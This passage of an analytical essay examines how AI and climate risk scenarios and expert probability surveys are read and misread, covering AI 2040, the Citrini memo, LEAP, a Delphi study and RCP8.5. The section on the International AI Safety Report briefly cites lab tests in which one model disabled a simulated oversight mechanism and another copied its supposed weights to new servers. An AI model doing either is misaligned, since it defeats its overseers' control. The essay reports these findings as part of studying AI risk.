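The 42% in the table is easy to misread. Hamamoto first reported it as the team's estimate of the plan's chance of success, and later corrected this. It applies only if someone tries Plan A. Multiplying it by 3 to 15% gives a chance of roughly 1 to 6% that the world both adopts the plan and reaches a great future. (This is a rough sum, since it combines Lifland's estimate with other people's.)

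Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a major deal with China and much of a slowdown by the companies both seemed unlikely, and that full openness about research was probably the least likely of all. Plan A needs all three. If each had a 40% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all three would be about 6%, well inside the authors' range. Asked whether humanity would solve the problems of AI in time, he said that, all things considered, it would not.

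### Which parts are predictions after all

The "not a prediction" label applies to the decision to adopt Plan A, and much less to what follows from it. Kokotajlo says readers should by default treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. In the terms used here, most of the story is a projection. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat", but its rivals have to behave believably.

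The label therefore does not answer criticism of the details. In the story the economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that any realistic scenario could include such a year. The figure is open to this criticism because the authors claim that their plan would lead to roughly this kind of growth. They say they are unsure of the numbers and confident only that AI would transform the economy.

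The team also tested the plan in role-playing games, with players acting as presidents, companies and AIs. About ten of roughly 100 games began with the United States and China already informally agreed on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the rest. But about two of these ten ended with a new American administration dropping the restrictions and AIs taking over. Since the organisers assumed the agreement at the start, the games can't help anyone estimate how likely such an agreement is.

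### Whether readers can tell what the authors want

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the most relevant criticism of the format in *Selective optimism*, an essay written to accompany the launch. The AI Futures Project, for which he had consulted part-time over the previous year, paid him to develop and write the essay but did not review it beforehand. The payment might have softened what he wrote, though the criticism is still strong.

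Ngo calls AI 2040 an optimistic forecast, something between a forecast and a recommendation. He grants that this format can show how the parts of a good future might fit together. But writers of optimistic forecasts leave out some futures as implausible and others as undesirable, and readers can't tell which reason applies. Readers also can't tell whether the authors included a feature because they want it or because they consider it realistic.

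Ngo's main example is the handover of control to AIs in 2040. It could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or one they chose because they could easily persuade people to aim for it. Ngo would want a far slower handover, and thinks the authors might agree but consider it unattainable. The story contains no slower handover, but readers can't tell from that alone whether the authors ruled one out or set it aside.

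Ngo makes a similar point about speed. The authors stress that their slowdown still allows enormous progress, including "five centuries in five years", which he doubts anyone wants. If they included it only because slowing down further seemed politically impossible, they may have made that even harder, since opponents can now say that even safety advocates favour rapid progress. He advised them to remove every date after the deal, but they put 2040 in the title. He worries that many people will remember only that the authors recommend handing power to AIs by then.

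One reader replied that the appendices already answer these questions, pointing to one on the plausibility and desirability of various policies and to a section on the handover that readers have to click to open. The scenario's supplements do answer them in part. The comparison of plans rates each plan for how likely it is and how well it would turn out, and another supplement, *Plan A assumptions*, separates recommendations from predictions. A note also marks one important detail as unwelcome. The dividend is $45,000 per American in 2032 but averages $1,200 for people elsewhere, which the authors describe as "a concession to political reality".

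But labelling a feature a prediction doesn't show whether the authors like it, as Kokotajlo illustrated with the dividend. He recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, expects that foreigners would get less, and would prefer equal shares in the long run. He called this a grey area and said there were too many such areas to go through. He also said the team had noticed the problem before launch and could have been clearer, perhaps by delaying publication. So the reply is right about whole plans but only partly right about individual features.

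The date in the title supports Ngo's complaint. Alexander wrote that the AIs start building superintelligence soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long. He was giving his own opinion, not the group's, but if he is right, the year in the title is partly a storytelling choice, which few readers would guess.

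Readers can also misjudge omissions. One commenter on the announcement objected that the authors had ignored the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. The authors had thought of this possibility but left it out of their main story. In their short story about Plan B, the president merges the resources of the main American labs into a single project, which is close to a government takeover.

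Since publication, at least one author has stopped favouring the 2029 deal as a first step. Kokotajlo now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same, which he considers more plausible and a better strategy. The team made a similar suggestion in August.

### The Citrini memo

Citrini Research gave its story, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, the form of a memo dated June 2028. The firm published it on 22 February 2026 with Alap Shah, who had suggested the question it explores. In the story, companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and managers with AI agents, and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The laid-off workers spend less and begin to default on their mortgages. Heavily indebted software firms also default, because their customers can now build their own programs.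 Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its October 2026 peak.

The preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction". It says the only aim is to model a possibility that others have neglected, and that readers may be better prepared for "left tail risks" as a result. Investors call very bad outcomes the left tail because charts of returns put losses on the left. The memo is also a projection, because the preface sets a condition, which is that optimism about AI proves correct and this turns out to be bad for markets.

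The preface doesn't give a probability. "Left tail" suggests a low one, but the expected loss from a 38% fall is about 0.4% if the chance is 1% and almost 6% if it is 15%. It is fair to say that Citrini endorsed the collapse as possible and worth preparing for, but not that it expected it to happen.

Some coverage presented the scenario as a prediction, or nearly did. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) said the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028, although the article said only that the economy "may" be caught in such a spiral. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, an article for *Fortune*, called the memo "financial fiction" and a few paragraphs later wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath" in private lending. The memo's style makes this an easy mistake. It opens with an unemployment rate 0.3 points worse than expected, a detail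 that a real market report would include and that makes the story more lifelike without making it a more precise forecast.

### Whether the memo moved the market

Shares fell in the days after publication, and commentators differed in how firmly they blamed the memo. Lichtenberg wrote that it "spooked markets". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the week's dip "may have been" partly caused by a work of fiction. RCM Alternatives' *When Skynet Writes a Substack*, an investment firm's blog post, said the S&P 500 "supposedly" fell about 1%. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a newsletter, listed larger falls for individual companies, including nearly 13% for IBM and 9% for the investment firm KKR.

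The timing fits, and Linas counted 16 million readers of the memo on the social network X. But worries about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year, and any one company's shares can fall for reasons specific to that company. This evidence supports a claim not much stronger than Bloomberg's, which was qualified with "may have been" and "partly".

Even if the memo caused the whole 1% dip, investors may still have heeded the disclaimer. Suppose for simplicity that shares will either fall 38% or stay where they are. Investors who raised the chance of the fall by 2.6 percentage points would value shares about 1% lower. Most investors also dislike risk, so an even smaller increase might be enough. A 1% dip is roughly what one would expect if investors read the memo as Citrini asked, as a tail risk that deserved slightly more weight.

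The economist Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the memo's reception to that of Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*. By Krugman's account, thousands of Americans panicked even though the broadcast included occasional notices that it was a drama. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, which is another reason to be careful about how much alarm to attribute to the memo.

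### Citadel Securities' reply

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied two days after the memo appeared. In *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), he mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of employment "with significant certainty from a hypothetical scenario posted on Substack". Citrini had not claimed certainty, so Flight was criticizing a forecast that Citrini had disclaimed in the preface.

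The reply's job-market evidence was mostly about the present. Unemployment stood at 4.28%, job ads for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and a survey found that the share of people using AI daily at work was fairly stable. These are good reasons to doubt that a collapse had begun in February 2026, but they are weaker evidence about 2028, and the memo's market peak was still eight months away.

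The more general arguments were stronger. Firms usually adopt new technology slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of easy uses. AI needs chips and electricity, so if companies tried to replace office workers all at once, the cost of computing would rise until some workers were cheaper to employ than AI. The owners of profitable companies also spend or invest at least part of their gains, which partly replaces the spending of laid-off workers.

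Flight concluded that a lasting collapse in demand would require five things to happen together: adoption speeds up sharply, AI replaces nearly all labour, governments do nothing to compensate, investment absorbs very little of the gains, and nothing limits the supply of computing. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all five would coincide about 3% of the time. They aren't independent, since rapid adoption would make near-total replacement more likely, and an even chance is too high for some of them. But 3% is a reasonable probability for a tail scenario. Much of the reply is compatible with the memo's preface, and refutes the memo only if it is read as a forecast, as some readers had read it.

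One argument goes further and implies that a version of the story is impossible. If measured output rises, spending on consumption, investment, government services or exports must rise with it, so output can't surge while total demand collapses. That would count even against a tail scenario, but only one in which output keeps rising through the crash. Flight accepts that demand could shrink if wages fell and nothing made up for the loss.

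Robert Armstrong, a *Financial Times* columnist who had criticised the memo, thought economic history might partly support it. Lichtenberg reports that Armstrong discussed the "Engels' pause", a period in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when output per person rose but wages stagnated. This precedent makes it more believable that workers could miss out on the gains from AI, but decades of stagnant wages are very different from 10.2% unemployment within about two years.

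### Why a disclaimer may not be enough

A disclaimer makes clear what a scenario's authors are claiming, but readers still form their own estimates of how likely the scenario is, and a detailed story may raise them. The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's conjunction experiments. In one, 245 Canadian students estimated the chances of events in the coming year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the rest considered an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, although an earthquake is only one of the ways such a flood could happen.

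Each student saw only one version, but people can make the same mistake when they see both. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

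The Citrini memo resembles the flood question more than the Linda question, because it supplies a cause. Someone who thinks a 38% fall in shares is unlikely may give it a higher probability after reading about the layoffs and defaults that lead to it. Part of that increase could be reasonable, since a reader who had never thought of this route to a crash should raise the estimate a little. The mistake is to think that the memo's particular crash is more likely than a crash of that size from any cause.

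Stating the odds as counts might help readers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% made this mistake. A line at the top of AI 2040 giving Plan A "between 3 and 15 chances in 100" might help readers more than the word "recommendation", though nobody seems to have tested this.

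These experiments don't show that either text raised anyone's estimates. The participants judged descriptions of a sentence or two, not long stories, and the experimenters compared different groups or different questions, not the same people's beliefs before and after reading. The differences in estimated probability were also small in absolute terms, at less than one percentage point in both the flood and the Istanbul studies. Nobody told the participants that a description was "not a prediction", so the results can't show whether a disclaimer weakens or removes the effect.

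AI 2040 could even have the opposite effect. Its authors wrote their plan as a story partly because they think most policy proposals look less likely to work, or at least messier, once someone describes in detail how they would succeed. For example, a deal with China may sound less achievable once the reader learns that it involves America building its new data centres in Mongolia so that China can destroy them.

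## How expert panels report low-probability risks from AI

AI 2027, AI 2040 and the Citrini memo each describe a future in detail. Another way to report a danger is to ask many experts how likely it is and publish the figures. A figure has no plot to make it seem more believable, but readers can still misunderstand it if they don't know exactly what the experts were judging or how the organisers combined the answers.

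### The LEAP survey

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are skilled general forecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

The panel estimated the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

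Experts and superforecasters also estimated when such an event would come if it came at all, and gave a 50% chance that it would be by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would be by 2031. A journalist could easily turn this into "experts expect an AI disaster by 2035". But half of 62% is 31%, so by these figures 2035 will probably pass without one. (This is approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two different questions.)

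The panel also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Here the Institute told forecasters what to assume about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

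| Assumed progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That fits the last two columns, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large by 2100 from any cause, including AI.

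The Institute's written summary describes the forecasters' reasoning on the catastrophe question but doesn't give the range of individual answers. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The summary does give a range for cybercrime. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031, with a 25% chance of at least $93 billion. That range shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree, since they could all give the same range or each be certain of a different number.

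### The median expert and the median future

The median in these results is the middle answer when the experts are ranked by the probability they gave. The expert who gave the median answer of 10% for 2100 thinks there is a 90% chance that no such catastrophe will happen, even if AI progress is rapid. If that expert ranked possible futures by the number of deaths caused by AI, the median future would contain no catastrophe on this scale. The same would be true if every expert had said 49%.

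It would therefore be wrong to write that the panel's median scenario has AI killing a tenth of humanity. The panel's answers about AI's importance are a better guide to what its members expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, which covers the eighth wave, reports that 53% of the experts who had also answered the first wave thought AI was most likely to be the "technology of the century".

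A 10% chance of losing at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, implies a mean of at least 80 million deaths. The median is a poor measure of the size of this risk, as it was for the reactor accidents in the 1975 study.

### Allowing for the pace of progress

The 10% also depends on rapid progress, so a forecast of the overall risk has to account for how likely rapid progress is. Suppose a reader gives rapid progress a 20% chance, slow progress 50% and an in-between pace 30%, and puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 in the in-between case at 4%. The overall risk is then (20% × 10%) + (50% × 2%) + (30% × 4%), or 4.2%. Quoting the 10% without its condition would more than double this estimate.

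A reader who expects faster progress can change the weights and keep the panel's other figures. With a 60% chance of rapid progress, 15% of slow and 25% of something in between, the total is 7.3%. Conditional forecasts therefore let people who disagree about timelines use the same survey.

The panel's own view of the pace of progress is harder to establish. The eighth wave asked when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI had arrived. The median forecast was by 2050, which suggests that most members thought the rapid scenario unlikely, but strictly this was a forecast of a future vote. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier revised its launch report after readers, including titotal, the critic of AI 2027's model, pointed out an error involving another question about other people's judgements. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of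 the panel to call it rapid, so that 20% would not be a probability of rapid progress.

The speed of AI progress does not account for all of the fivefold difference in risk between the two scenarios. Progress might be slow because governments had restricted AI, and those restrictions could also reduce the risk in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

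### What the Delphi experts judged more than 10% likely

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which organisers repeat their questions after showing respondents the group's answers and reasons, so that people can reconsider. There were three rounds, and 214 experts completed them all. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts rating each of the 24 risks ranged from 34 to 163.

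For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They first assumed "business as usual", meaning that organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. They then repeated this, assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks. Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic efforts, it was at least 10% for only five risks, but still at least 5% for all 24.

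People who publicised the study paraphrased its business-as-usual baseline in ways that changed its meaning. The University of Queensland (2026) press release said the result applied "if no action is taken to reduce risk", but existing practices include a good deal of action, such as the safety tests that companies already run. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase "under current trajectories", which makes the baseline sound like a forecast. A trajectory could include measures that are already on the way. For example, some LEAP forecasters pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026, and it isn't clear whether a Delphi expert should have counted those as existing practice.

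Saeri and colleagues reported the highest probability of catastrophe for "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. The average estimate was 21.5% under business as usual and about 12% with pragmatic efforts. A forecast would have to weight the two scenarios by how likely each is. A reader who thought them equally likely would put the probability of catastrophe at about 17%.

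The study counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. So it did not find a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of the 18 risks. The financial threshold is much easier to reach. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so an expert who added up five such years would pass $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of it. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because estimates of current damage already exceeded that.

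The 10% line is not very firm either. Saeri and colleagues call it a descriptive reference level and say that small changes to their scale could move some risks across it. For false information, the average was 12.8%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes 10%.

The 18 risks can't be combined as if they were independent. They overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and one event could set off several others. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high. The averages imply only that it is at least 21.5%, the largest of them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts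 Warn* (2026) opened with a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years, which is compatible with that minimum. Still, many readers would picture a million deaths, when a large enough financial loss would also have counted.

The Delphi and LEAP results are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 15% chance, by 2031, of any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Such an event should be much more likely than a catastrophe on the Delphi study's scale caused by dangerous capabilities alone, yet the Delphi panel gave that catastrophe a higher probability. This may partly be because the Delphi scale included gradual harms, such as the erosion of civil rights, that don't amount to a single event. The Delphi respondents were also specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may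 be more worried than other experts. LEAP also reported medians, while the Delphi study reported means.

### How the choice of average changes the tail

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is about 10.6%. An organiser who reports the mean can say that the panel put the risk above 10%, although three of the five experts put it at 2% or less.

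The most worried expert supplies three-quarters of that mean. Without that person the mean would be about 3.3%, and if the 40% became 80%, the mean would rise to 18.6% while the median stayed at 2%. The mean hardly responds to extreme optimism, however. If the first expert changed 0.1% to one in a million, the mean would still be about 10.6%. For unlikely events, then, a mean mostly reflects how many people are very worried and how worried they are. (The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same way in either direction, is 2.4%.)

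There is still a good argument for the mean. If one of the five estimates is right and a reader has no idea which, the reader's own probability should be their average, 10.6%. Eight percentage points of that come from the one-in-five chance that the true risk is 40%, which the median does not reflect. The argument for the median is that one careless or unusually anxious respondent can't move it far. A reader who gave the most worried expert only a 5% chance of being right, and trusted the other four equally, would arrive at about 5%. Neither average is correct for every reader, so a panel's organisers should publish both, along with the spread.

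Saeri and colleagues report that the experts in their Delphi study disagreed most about the tails. For many of the 18 risks, the median may be well below the mean, which anyone can check because the data are public. Until someone does, it is safer to write that the panel's average was above 10% than that "experts believe" the probability is above 10%. Many respondents are also listed as coauthors, but that doesn't show whether a particular person answered 1% or 40%.

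### The International AI Safety Report

The third assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), puts no probability on an AI catastrophe. It gives governments a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

The 2026 report covers "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition narrowed the scope to complement other work, including that of a United Nations panel. Environmental harm was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% in the Delphi study even with pragmatic efforts. The report omits it because of scope, so its absence is not evidence that the writers thought it minor.

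Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk's inclusion in their report "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". They make no specific policy recommendations, and according to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. A newspaper could fairly attribute a finding to the report's writing team, but not to "30 governments".

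Bengio and colleagues' report presents four scenarios of AI progress to 2030, taken from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the OECD. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, it slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, it continues, and AI can do many professional computer tasks that take people a month. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible, give none a probability and say there is little agreement on which is most likely. As with National Grid's energy scenarios, it would be a mistake to give each a 25% chance. The paper carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's views, so the scenarios aren't official OECD forecasts.

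The report quotes other people's probabilities. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The fourth scenario depends on what AI can do in 2030, not on how fast it improves along the way, so these aren't probabilities for that scenario. The estimates may also be out of date, since the top of METR's November range for Anthropic already matched the threefold speed-up the forecasters were asked about.

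Bengio and colleagues describe experts' disagreement about the most extreme risk, that people permanently lose control of AI, instead of averaging their views. Some experts think that even human extinction is plausible. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. This description is more useful than a single number for working out what evidence would settle the matter, but less useful for setting a budget.

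When expert panels give no probability, journalists tend to quote individuals' guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed several, from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to AI researcher Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust. As the article noted, some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so the figures aren't comparable. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the Safety Report's senior advisers, gave 10 to 20%, a figure that isn't in the report, and called all such estimates wild guesses.

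The writers were much more definite about current systems, which they judged to lack the abilities needed to escape human control. They did find early signs in laboratory tests. One model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, and in another test a model copied what it had been told were its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Their only conclusions about later systems were that the relevant abilities were improving and that nobody could say when, or whether, those abilities would become dangerous.

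Axios relayed the first of these judgements as a statement about "today's systems", but the writers had reviewed evidence published before December 2025, so they were judging the systems of 2025. Because AI changes quickly, quotations about "current" AI should include a date.

### Harms that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can write a complete list of the ways frontier AI might cause a catastrophe. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where doctors testing a new drug know that it might damage the liver and what liver damage looks like, so they mainly need to find out how often it happens. With frontier AI, people have imagined only some of the possible disasters. If a report leaves out a disaster that nobody has imagined, the omission does not reflect a judgement about it.

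Carpenter and colleagues also say that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't specify the possible outcomes. That seems too strong for a question like LEAP's, which defines a catastrophe by its death toll and leaves the mechanism open. A forecaster can add some probability for causes that nobody has thought of. But forecasters may not add enough, since people in the fault-tree experiments gave too little weight to a branch marked "all other".

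The Delphi study is more likely to miss harms that nobody has imagined, because its 24 categories came from 74 existing frameworks and a new harm would count only if it happened to fit one of them. The study also couldn't properly rate the welfare of AI systems, even though it was one of the categories, because the scale had no place for harm to an AI. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts and cautioned that the low scores didn't mean the risk was unimportant.

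Carpenter and colleagues propose a method called dark speculation. One team writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and the two repeat the process. They based it on a 2024 American terrorism insurance exercise in which insurers estimated their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The insurers did not have to estimate the probability of such an attack, and adding that estimate is the harder part of the proposal.

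A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows what this could achieve. The expected yearly loss from each kind of disaster is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose there are three kinds, each happening once in 50 years on average and costing $100 billion, so the true expected loss is $6 billion a year. Analysts who know the frequency and cost of only the one kind that has already happened would estimate $2 billion. If a team of writers imagines a second kind and the underwriters price it correctly, the estimate rises to $4 billion, which is closer to the truth. But the analysts still couldn't tell from the exercise whether the true figure was $6 billion or $60 billion. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove this kind of ignorance, and they base their argument that it is better than relying on history alone on a mathematical model rather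 than a trial with real AI risks.

Speculation can also lower an estimate, because writing out each step may show that a vaguely frightening disaster would need a long series of unlikely events. But Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to be rich in causal detail, and such detail led Tversky and Kahneman's participants to overestimate. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers helps, since people may be attached to stories they invented. It may not prevent overestimation, though, because Tversky and Kahneman's participants hadn't invented their stories either. The underwriters could also estimate the chance of each broad type of disaster before they read any story about it.

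## RCP8.5: a high-end climate scenario read as the expected one

Some forecasts in the AI surveys applied only if AI progress was rapid, so a reader who dropped that condition would overstate the risk. Climate research has a much larger example of the same mistake in RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions. Its developers placed it near the top of the range and attached no likelihood to it, yet for more than a decade many scientists, officials and journalists presented it as the expected future.

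### What RCP8.5 described

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". Researchers published four of these pathways in 2011 so that climate modelling groups could all simulate the same futures. The 8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, which measures how far human activity has shifted the planet's energy balance since pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. The other three reach 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0.

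RCP8.5 came from IIASA, a research institute in Austria. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) bases it on a revised version of A2, the IPCC's 2000 scenario of a divided world. In this scenario, the population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly and governments adopt no climate policy. Coal use rises almost tenfold, and greenhouse gas emissions triple from their 2000 level. Energy efficiency improves by only 0.5% a year, about half the historical rate, so the energy needed per dollar of output falls by about 39% over a century, compared with 63% at the historical rate.

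The IPCC's 2013 report projected that RCP8.5 would bring 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100, with a "likely" range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. "Likely" here describes only how the climate would respond to those emissions, not the chance that people will emit that much, so a reader who sees it next to 5.4°C can easily mistake a projection for a forecast.

According to Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, the developers meant RCP8.5 to represent about the 90th percentile of the no-policy baseline scenarios available at the time. Modellers publish scenarios for many reasons, including to explore extremes, so this ranking among published scenarios doesn't imply a 10% chance of an outcome at least that high. Even if it did, the 10% would apply only to a world without climate policy. A reader who gave such a world a 30% chance would have to cut the 10% to 3%.

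Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the four RCPs, told Hausfather that emissions can get as high as in RCP8.5 only through a combination of factors, such as fast population growth together with heavy coal use. He thought a forcing of 6 or 7 watts per square metre was more likely because many more combinations lead to it. For the same reason, several independent factors rarely reach their worst values together.

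### How it came to be called "business as usual"

Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5, described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Riahi later said he had meant that it was at the higher end of the possible baselines, and wished he had been clearer. "Business as usual" can mean a world without climate policy, and RCP8.5 was one of many possible futures of that kind. The phrase can also mean what will happen if people carry on as they are, which is how readers understood it.

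The label "business as usual" remained ambiguous for years. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*, quotes a 2021 defence of it by Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They called it "100% accurate" to describe RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway that relies on fossil fuels and has no climate policies. They had a point in that narrow sense, but the label also suggests that no other future without climate policy is as likely.

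The design of the set made the misreading easy. Only RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, so it was the obvious baseline for researchers who wanted to compare the world with and without such policy. But four teams had built the four pathways with different models and different assumptions about population and growth, so the gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 didn't measure the effect of policy. The developers had warned against using RCP8.5 as the reference for the others. Researchers planned a fuller set of social and economic scenarios to fix this, but it came out in 2017, about five years late.

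Climate modellers also had good reasons to keep using RCP8.5, whether or not it was likely. Strong warming stands out from natural variation, which makes its effects easier to detect, and using the same scenario lets modellers compare new results with old ones.

In *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (2026), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. reports that RCP8.5 accounted for more than half of all references to the four pathways in the US government's 2018 climate assessment, and nearly 60% in an IPCC report on the oceans and ice. In the IPCC's main assessment of 2013 and 2014, it accounted for about a third, not far above the quarter an even split would give. By early 2020, researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day that invoked RCP8.5. In 2026 the rate was about 30 a day, including studies that used its successor.

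These counts measure how widely people used the scenario, but not how often they misused it, because they include studies that treat it as a stress test as well as studies that treat it as a forecast. The best available figure for misuse is much vaguer. Hausfather wrote in 2019 that "hundreds" of papers had called RCP8.5 business as usual.

The 2018 American assessment also claimed that actual emissions were tracking RCP8.5. That was roughly true up to the early 2010s, but it was weak evidence about 2100. The climate researcher Glen Peters pointed out that all scenarios look on track in their early years because they start from the same emissions. Emissions have grown more slowly since the early 2010s, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

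The successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same forcing in a different way. Its population peaks around 2050, while its economy grows very fast on fossil fuels. Modellers tried five accounts of how society might develop, and only one could produce emissions that high. They nevertheless gave SSP5-8.5 top priority in the simulations for the IPCC's next assessment, largely for continuity, according to Pielke.

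In 2022, the IPCC addressed the business-as-usual label, which had been in circulation for eleven years. In a passage quoted in the University of Hamburg's blog post *RCP-8.5*, the IPCC said that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring high-end risks but "should therefore not be presented" as typical business-as-usual projections.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Climate scientists had argued a decade before RCP8.5 about whether this kind of mistake was avoidable. In 2001 the IPCC projected between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming by 2100, using emissions scenarios it had published in 2000 without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that a government would respond very differently to a one-in-ten chance of 5.8°C than to a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the experts gave no odds, he argued, users who knew less about the subject would supply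 their own. Some would treat every scenario as equally likely without noticing that this was an assumption.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that scientists can estimate the probability of many natural events from repeated observations or experiments, but that the century's emissions will happen only once and depend on what people choose to do. Any odds would therefore be opinions, they argued, and publishing them with the authority of science would hide how little anyone knows. Schneider accepted that the odds would be subjective, but thought an expert's considered judgement was better than a user's guess.

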